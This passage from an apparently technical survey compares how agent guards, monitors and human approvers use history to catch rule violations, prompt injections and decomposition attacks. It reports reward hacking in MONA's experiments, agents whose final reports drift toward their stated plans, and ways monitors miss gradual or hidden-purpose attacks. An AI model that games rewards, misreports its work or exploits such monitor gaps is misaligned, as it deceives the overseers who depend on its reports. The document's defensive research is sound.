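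ContrAgent's results on SOPBench depend less on the order of calls. Depending on the model, 74% to 100% of the violations ContrAgent caught in recorded runs concerned a value or a threshold. A rule of this kind needs no memory if it compares an argument with a fixed limit, but it does if the limit came from an earlier call or the value is a running total. The reported figures do not separate these cases. Xiao and colleagues also constructed four short runs in which every call was acceptable on its own but the sequence broke a rule, such as a run with three transfers where the rule allows two. ContrAgent caught all four violations. A check without memory cannot catch any of them, so this result confirms the theory, but it does not show how often such violations occur.

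MENTOR's comparison with other guards comes closest to separating memory from advice. Progent checks each call against its own arguments, although a language model may rewrite its rules during the run. AgentSpec's rules can read earlier calls and their results. On MANTRA, a benchmark that Anand and colleagues created, the average success rates over four domains and four open-weight agents were:

| Guard | Successful runs |
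|---|---|
| None | 45.6% |
| Progent | 46.4% |
| AgentSpec | 50.5% |
| MENTOR | 65.1% |

Access to the history may explain AgentSpec's small lead over Progent, but the two also obtained their rules in different ways. MENTOR's larger lead over AgentSpec cannot come from access to the history alone, since both have it, and both got their rules from the same translation procedure. MENTOR also suggests permitted calls and interprets tool results with a language model, whereas AgentSpec uses keywords. In one task, AgentSpec correctly blocked a business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs, but 5 runs then ended without any flight. A checker with access to the history can recognise a forbidden call, but the agent may still need help finding a permitted one.

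### When a model writes the wrong policy

A checker enforces its policy even if the policy doesn't match what the user wanted. Sapien's generator wrote some policies that were too strict, for example by requiring the name "London Luxury Hotel" when the database contained "London Luxury". Others were too loose. One restricted which payment the agent could edit but not who the new recipient could be, and another misspelled a parameter, which left the real one unrestricted. An automatic comparison with the tool's documentation would have caught the misspelling.

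The user's request may be unclear. If two people named Bob have written to the user, "reply to Bob" fits both, and Sapien permits a reply to either. An attacker who uses the name Bob could benefit from this. Tiffany and colleagues suggest asking the user to clarify the request before the policy is written.

Which model writes the rules can matter a great deal. Anand and colleagues had several models translate the same manuals into rules and measured how often a Qwen3 agent succeeded in all three of its runs. For a set of office procedures, the rate was 68% with GPT-5.5's rules, 64% with Claude Opus 5's and 34% with Claude Sonnet's. For retail, Claude Sonnet's rules did slightly better than Claude Opus 5's. In a smaller test by Kamath and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a retail policy for Agent-C that gave the same compliance and utility as the handwritten one. A model that writes good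 rules for one domain may therefore not do so for another.

MENTOR tests its rules before use. One language model writes the rules, another writes example runs and labels each as compliant or not, and a program looks for disagreements between the rules and the labels. This catches translation errors, but not when both models misread the manual in the same way. For ContrAgent, people inspected the contracts, and a program can search the library for contradictions, though a library without contradictions can still contain a wrong rule or lack a necessary one.

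Correct rules still fail if the checker's record of events is wrong. MENTOR uses a language model called the *labeler* to turn requests and text results into facts for its record. In one MANTRA domain, the Qwen3 agent succeeded in all three runs on 80% of tasks with GPT-4.1 as the labeler, but on only 2% with Qwen3.6. Without any guard, the agent succeeded in all five runs on 33% of tasks, so a checker with a bad labeler can be much worse than none. After additional training on labels from GPT-4.1, a small open-weight model labeled about as well as GPT-4.1.

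### Harms that depend on the meaning of text

Most of the attacks that Sapien failed to rule out depend on the meaning of a text (82.1% on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon). The harm is usually in a file, message or answer that the agent writes. Suppose a user asks the agent to email a summary of some notes. Sapien can require the agent to read the notes first and can limit it to one email to the right address, but no comparison of stored values can establish that the summary is faithful.

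The decision requires a test of whether the email is faithful to the notes, which an automaton's transition table does not provide. More memory or a more detailed log would not help, because the trace already contains both the notes and the email.

Some harms involve no tool call, so they never reach the gate. For example, one attack goal in AgentDojo is to make the agent say a particular sentence to the user. This goal accounts for 36% of the AgentDojo attack instances that succeeded against Sapien. 82% of the AgentDojo attacks that ContrAgent missed involved no harmful tool call. In the other 18%, the harmful call contained only values that were legitimate for the task.

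Fixed text patterns can cover part of the gap. On R-Judge, ContrAgent detected 87.0% of the unsafe records, and 97.0% of its alarms were correct. The general rules of Kekatos and colleagues flagged only 23.6% of the unsafe records. ContrAgent probably did better largely because its contracts were built from the benchmark's own list of risks and it could search messages for patterns. Detecting the unsafe records it missed would have required interpreting their meaning.

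Program code raises the same difficulty. A tool that sends money takes the recipient and amount as arguments, while a tool that runs arbitrary Python takes one long text whose effect is hard to predict. Tiffany and colleagues switched off the general Python tool for all agents in their Toolathlon test. *LEANGUARD* blocks calls whose effects it cannot determine, including general shell commands, which is safe but can stop legitimate work.

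A Sapien policy can call a language model during a check to answer questions that code cannot settle. The model receives only the texts it needs, such as the notes and the proposed email, and answers yes or no. An attacker may fool it with instructions hidden in those texts, but the policy's other conditions still apply after a wrong "yes", so the email can go only to the right address. These checks added 1.4 to 3.5 seconds to an average AgentDojo task, far more than all of Sapien's ordinary checks combined.

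## People and models as step-by-step approvers

Many agents pause before a consequential action and ask a person or a second model to approve it. Like any other checker, this approver can use only the information it receives and remembers.

### One task, four approvers

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay invoice 31 from Acme and to send the auditor a report with summary totals. Four rules apply:

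- No payment may exceed $5,000.
- The agent may pay only an account that an earlier lookup returned.
- It may pay each invoice only once.
- It may not send the auditor any file that contains raw invoice rows.

The agent proposes ten actions:

1. Look up Acme, which returns account A17.
2. Open invoice 31, for $4,200.
3. Read an email that mentions account C88.
4. Pay $4,200 to A17 for invoice 31.
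5. Open the table of all invoices.
6. Copy its raw rows into report.csv.
7. Calculate the totals and add them to report.csv.
8. Look up the auditor's email address.
9. Pay $4,200 to A17 for invoice 31.
10. Send report.csv to the auditor.

The rules allow the first eight actions. Step 9 pays the invoice again, and step 10 sends the auditor raw rows.

An approver who sees only the proposed action is a memoryless check. Such an approver can enforce the $5,000 limit, but steps 4 and 9 are the same action, so the approver must either allow the double payment or block the legitimate one. Step 10 also looks harmless, because the auditor is the right recipient and the file's name doesn't reveal its contents.

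An approver who rereads the whole transcript before each decision has the full history variable and can apply all four rules.

An approver with three fields has a much smaller monitor state. The fields list the accounts that lookups have returned, the invoices the agent has paid, and the files that contain raw rows. Before step 9, they hold A17, invoice 31 and report.csv, which is enough for the approver to block both violations.

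An approver who works from a written summary depends on what the summary's author included. "The agent has paid invoice 31 and prepared the auditor's report" is enough to block step 9 but not to decide step 10, because the same sentence would fit a run in which the report contains only totals. An approver who sees only that sentence must give the same answer in both runs, and the answer will be wrong in one of them. A person who approves actions from memory has the same problem, because their monitor state is whatever they remember.

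### Checking rules and predicting usefulness

Approval can mean that an action breaks no rule, or that it will help with the rest of the task. The construction covers only rules. No later step can repair a bad prefix, so an approver can check a rule using only the record and the proposed action. To judge whether the action will help, the approver also has to predict what the agent will do later. For example, opening the table of invoices at step 5 helps only if the agent goes on to calculate the totals, and even a perfect record of steps 1 to 4 doesn't show whether it will.

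Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, use such predictions to train agents. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The method is meant to prevent *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward through behaviour that its designers do not want. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise the reward for its current action plus the expected rewards for later ones:

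r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …

The agent can therefore learn to take an early action only because it makes a later reward easier to obtain. MONA maximises a sum that concerns the current step alone:

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn long plans, but training favours only plans whose individual steps the overseer considers promising.

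The overseer can still take the past into account when training is on single steps. The state sᵢ can include the full record, so the overseer can give a second payment at step 9 a low score because the agent already paid at step 4. The score for step 9 still doesn't affect the training signal for step 4, so MONA's protection still holds. Without a record, the overseer would have to give both payments the same score, and training could teach the agent to pay twice.

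### What the overseer sees in MONA

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three environments. In the first, a language model writes ten tests for a programming problem, then writes code and is rewarded for each test the code passes. The overseer, a fixed language model, receives the problem and the tests and checks whether each test is valid and correct, but not whether the tests cover the problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to write correct but trivial tests, followed by code that passed them without solving the problem. The agent trained with MONA received a lower measured reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

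This overseer could see the tests and could have judged their coverage if its instructions had included that task, so more memory would not have improved it.

In the second environment, an agent summarises a loan application and then accepts or rejects the loan from the summary alone. The applicant's nationality always predicts the rewarded decision, while income minus expenses predicts it only 70% of the time. The overseer sees only the summary and penalises any reference to nationality. The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning never mentioned nationality, but it learned to describe the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones, and its later decisions followed that tone. The MONA agent did not learn to encode nationality in this way.

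The overseer could not have detected the code just by seeing the original application, because a gloomy summary of one English applicant's finances may simply be cautious. Farquhar and colleagues detected the dependence by changing only the applicant's nationality and comparing the results. Like the rule about information flow, "the decision does not depend on nationality" is a claim about several possible runs, so it is not a property of a single trace.

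The third environment is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects this, but the agent can block the camera with a box and collect the reward twice. Farquhar and colleagues calculated the approval for each move from the value of each position under a policy that behaves as intended, rather than asking a person or model. The positions of the boxes already show whether one is blocking the camera, so this overseer needs no history.

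MONA's protection depends on the overseer predicting results instead of observing them. In a variant of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model decide on the loan from the agent's summary and used the outcome as the approval score. The agent again learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary.

MONA does not prevent hacks within a single step either. In the programming task, the agent could write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. Farquhar and colleagues recommend steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. Smaller steps also spread the evidence over more of the history, so the overseer's record matters more. The experiments provide little evidence on this, because both environments with language models have only two steps.

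### Where the gap in step-by-step approval comes from

For safety properties, judging one action at a time is in principle at least as powerful as judging a complete history. Suppose a reviewer can tell whether any history is a bad prefix. If it sees the history h and the proposed action a before each step, it can judge the extended history ha. It reaches the same verdict as it would at the end of the run, but early enough to block the action.

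This suggests that step-by-step approval is limited by what the approver observes and remembers. Experiments largely support this, but they also show that approvers who have the record they need often fail to use it.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) comes close to a direct test for models. The benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts and two kinds of attack. In a *decomposition attack*, the user splits a harmful goal into requests that look innocent. In a *prompt injection attack*, the harmful instruction arrives in a tool result, such as an email. An alarm counts as timely if it comes after the agent first commits to something harmful and before the agent carries out the overall goal.

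The table shows results for Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight Google model, with at most 10% false alarms on harmless runs:

| What the monitor reads and judges | Decomposition: detected | Timely | Injection: detected | Timely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current message; judges the action in it | 78.4% | 33.4% | 81.5% | 62.4% |
| Whole transcript so far; judges the current action | 94.3% | 43.3% | 99.7% | 94.9% |
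| Quotes that a model extracts from the transcript | 93.2% | 49.5% | 99.5% | 90.0% |
| Whole transcript so far; judges the overall intent | 95.6% | 16.6% | no usable setting | |

The first two monitors both judge the agent's current action after each message it sends. The main difference is that one also sees the history, which raised detection by 16 to 18 percentage points. The monitor without history still detected about four in five attacks, so many of the harmful runs probably contain a message that looks suspicious by itself.

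The monitor in the last row has the same history, but it judges the content of the conversation when it should judge what the agent does. In the harmless injection runs, the agent refuses to follow the planted instruction, but the instruction is still in the transcript and the monitor reacts to it. Even at its best setting, the monitor raised an alarm on 63% of these runs.

Most of the untimely alarms in decomposition attacks came too early, often on preparatory steps. The reported timely rates are also somewhat optimistic, because Pramod and colleagues chose the alarm thresholds on the same runs they used to measure those rates. When the thresholds came from separate data, the rates for decomposition attacks fell by about 12 points on average. One model wrote all the agents' messages and tool results, so real transcripts may be harder to judge.

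Approving every step also gives an imperfect approver more opportunities to make a mistake. If the chance of a false alarm is 5% at each step and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 40% after ten steps. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) shows this problem in monitors that judge a trace one step at a time. The share of sound traces that they passed ranged from 17.8% for a small DeepSeek model to 96.7% for Anthropic's Fable 5. Average balanced accuracy, the mean of the detection rate and the share of sound traces passed, was 61.4% for these monitors and 63.7% for monitors that read the whole trace. This small gap does not isolate the effect of judging steps separately, because the stepwise monitors also lacked the later steps and the conclusion.

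### A record and a rule for using it

Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, varied what a monitor knows and whether it has an explicit rule for using that knowledge. In these tests, an assistant serves several customers, and a monitor must decide whether the assistant has given one customer another's data. The two possible values, such as two delivery addresses, are equally plausible, so the monitor cannot detect a leak from the conversation alone.

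| What the monitor has | Accuracy without a comparison rule | Accuracy with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Only the conversation | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| A second run with other customers' data changed | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The customer's true stored value | 68.2% | 100% |

In the top right cell, the monitor had to predict the second run before applying the rule, and its accuracy stayed at chance. Its predicted value matched the real one only 1.2% of the time. Monitors given the true value but not the rule also did poorly, although they only had to compare two values.

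Some leaks were visible in the conversation, such as a blood type in place of a delivery address. A simple program detected all of these, but seven language models detected only 58.9% on average. Adding one sentence to ask whether the value was of the right kind raised the average to 83.8%. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so current models may need less guidance. Xu found no clear relation between capability and accuracy, but a sample of nine models could reveal only a strong one.

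### How much people gain from the history

Hossain and colleagues ran a similar comparison with 80 volunteers. Each acted as an approver for 12 proposed actions, half of them unsafe, in workflows of up to 12 steps. Twenty people used each of four interfaces:

| What the approver sees | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
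| Also its exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

People approved fewer unsafe actions as they received more information. The effect of the log alone is unclear, because the third interface also added the user's instructions. Even with both, people approved almost a third of the unsafe actions.

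The fourth interface highlights the relevant earlier steps and states their combined effect, for example that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows. It adds no facts, so any improvement must come from how the information is arranged. After adjustment for other factors, it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 to an increase of 3.8. For violations that passed through several intermediate files, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with either interface.

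These results support the prediction that approvers make fewer mistakes when they can see the relevant past. They also show that a complete log is not enough, because a person still has to find three relevant entries among a dozen, keep them in mind and apply the right rule.

### "Nobody has listed the bad sequences"

The construction starts from a set of bad prefixes, but for most agents nobody has written that set down. Pramod and colleagues argue that the set of harmful intentions cannot be known in advance, so any written safety specification is incomplete.

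The theorem about the full record requires only that each history either is or is not a bad prefix. An approver who recognises a bad history on reading it can therefore judge step by step without having described such histories beforehand. Reducing the record to a small monitor state does require an explicit rule, because without one nobody can calculate which parts are safe to discard. An approver meant to catch unforeseen harms therefore needs something close to the full transcript.

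Some sequences may be harmful in ways that no approver would recognise, even with the whole history. This is one of the reasons for MONA, which aims to avoid training agents to follow strategies that people do not understand. The same limit applies to a reviewer who reads the complete run at the end, so it is not specific to judging one step at a time.

### "The transcript omits the agent's purpose"

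Copying a folder of images may be a backup or the first step of a theft. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) describes a case of covert copying in which a monitor given only the low-level actions classified the task as harmless. When given the agent's written reasoning, the monitor detected the malicious purpose. In rare cases the reasoning slightly reduced detection, probably because the monitor overanalysed harmful actions and explained them away.

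A monitor cannot observe an agent's purpose directly, and recording the agent's reasoning can narrow this gap. But written reasoning may be incomplete or misleading, and an agent that learns to hide its purpose from the monitor will not write it down. For many rules, designers can avoid the problem by describing effects instead of purposes. Checking the rule "Copy these images only to the folder the user named" requires knowing the destination of each copy, which a log can record reliably.

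Other questions about purpose require comparing several runs. For example, an agent might behave well only when it detects that someone is watching. Xu points out that no single transcript can establish this, because the claim compares the agent's behavior in two situations. Even with a longer record of the first run, the approver would still need a second run.

### "Long transcripts exceed anyone's attention"

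Rereading the whole transcript before every action quickly adds up to a lot of reading. If each step adds w words, the approver reads w · n(n + 1)/2 words over n steps. At 500 words per step, that is 27,500 words for ten steps and about 250 million for 1,000 steps, although the final transcript contains only 500,000.

Ordinary runs are already long enough for this to matter. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents. The sessions averaged about 61 tool calls each, for a total of 355,942. At 500 words per call, an approver who reread the whole log before approving each of 61 calls would read almost a million words. At the median of 38.6 seconds people needed per decision when the log had at most 12 steps, 1,000 approvals would take almost 11 hours. Longer logs would slow each decision further.

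People also overlook details in shorter records. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people using a web-browsing agent. In the first, participants found the trace of the agent's actions long and repetitive. One task was to calculate the savings from annual aquarium passes, and in 10 of 12 attempts the participant left a wrong answer uncorrected. In another task, one participant relied on a log entry that incorrectly listed three items in a shopping cart instead of two, an error that closer reading of the log would not have revealed.

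In the third study, a new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped participants find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. Participants who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. According to Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a trace detailed enough to reveal errors is too long to read, but an overview of the process can hide them.

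When Xu extended transcripts from 2 to 64 turns and supplied both the second run and the comparison rule, only two of seven models became less accurate, by up to 39 points, while the others stayed level or improved. Xu also cites work by Hills and colleagues on agents that spread a hidden task across many code changes. Monitors that received more of the history were still easy to evade, but adding a monitor that tracked links between suspicious changes reduced the share of gradual attacks that went undetected from 93% to 47%.

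Approvers with limited attention have good reason not to reread the whole transcript, but they still need to judge each action in light of what came before. For a known rule, a few stored fields can give them the history they need in place of the transcript.

### "A summary may merge histories that need different verdicts"

When nobody has written down the rules, an approver could read a free-text summary instead of a long transcript, and agents already write such summaries for their users. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the summaries in their 5,851 coding sessions with the recorded actions. The agent's final report referred to about one action in eleven. A language model given only the report could reconstruct about a fifth of the log, even though it had to name only the types of action. Reports on sessions that later needed human correction were no more complete.

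A summary can omit a lot and still be adequate. The Boolean for the file rule omits nearly everything and is still exact. But its designer used the rule to decide what to keep, whereas these agents were writing for a developer who wanted to know the result, and no rule determined what they had to include.

Distortion is a more serious problem. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also compared the reports with the plans that agents had stated earlier. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report leaned towards the plan, although in general the reports did not resemble the plan more than the actual work. An approver who relies on such a report therefore gets the least accurate picture when the agent did something unexpected. A hijacked agent could also deliberately write a false report, which would violate the requirement that a program be unable to overwrite its monitor's state.

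Other summaries can help a monitor. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* reports that detection improved when a model summarised individual interactions and then combined the summaries, and that stronger models improved more. In the study by Pramod and colleagues, the monitor that worked from extracted quotes performed about as well as the one that judged the current action from the whole transcript. The extractor still had to read the transcript each time, so this method gives the evaluator less to read but doesn't reduce what the system as a whole has to store or read.

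A designer can test a summary by taking two histories that need different verdicts on the same next action and checking whether their summaries differ in the relevant detail. For example, one history might include sending a report with raw rows, and the other sending a report with only totals. Passing such tests does not prove that a summary is adequate for every rule, but one failure reveals a distinction that the approver will miss.

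### Combining stored fields with transcript review

A practical system can use explicit fields for known rules and reserve transcript review for everything else. In the ten-step task, a program would use the tool calls, never the agent's description of them, to update the lists of accounts, paid invoices and files containing raw rows. It could then block steps 9 and 10 without asking anyone. A person or model would review what the fields do not cover, such as misleading totals in the report.

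Hossain and colleagues used a monitor, a program that works alone, to block actions by two small language-model agents under attack. It reduced the number of runs with unauthorised actions from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one agent, and from 58 to 7 out of 120 for the other. With the monitor, each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs.

The monitor returns "unknown" when its record is incomplete, and in this test the gate blocked those actions too. One agent completed 76.7% of its harmless runs when part of the log was missing, compared with 83.3% when the log was complete. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending uncertain cases to a person, with a note of what evidence is missing.

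An approver does not have to reread the transcript at every step either. In the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, only 1,148 tool calls (0.3%) matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents. If an approver reread the transcript only before such commands, a run of 1,000 steps would need about three reviews. At 500 words per step, the approver would read at most 1.5 million words instead of 250 million. Agents that send messages or move money would need more frequent reviews, because more of their actions are irreversible.

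The system should keep the full log even if the approver rarely reads it. When a review uncovers a harmful sequence that no rule covers, the designer can write a new rule, add the field it needs and replay old logs to see how often the rule would have raised an alarm. If another agent attempts the same sequence, the check runs automatically, so the approver no longer has to notice the sequence in a long transcript.
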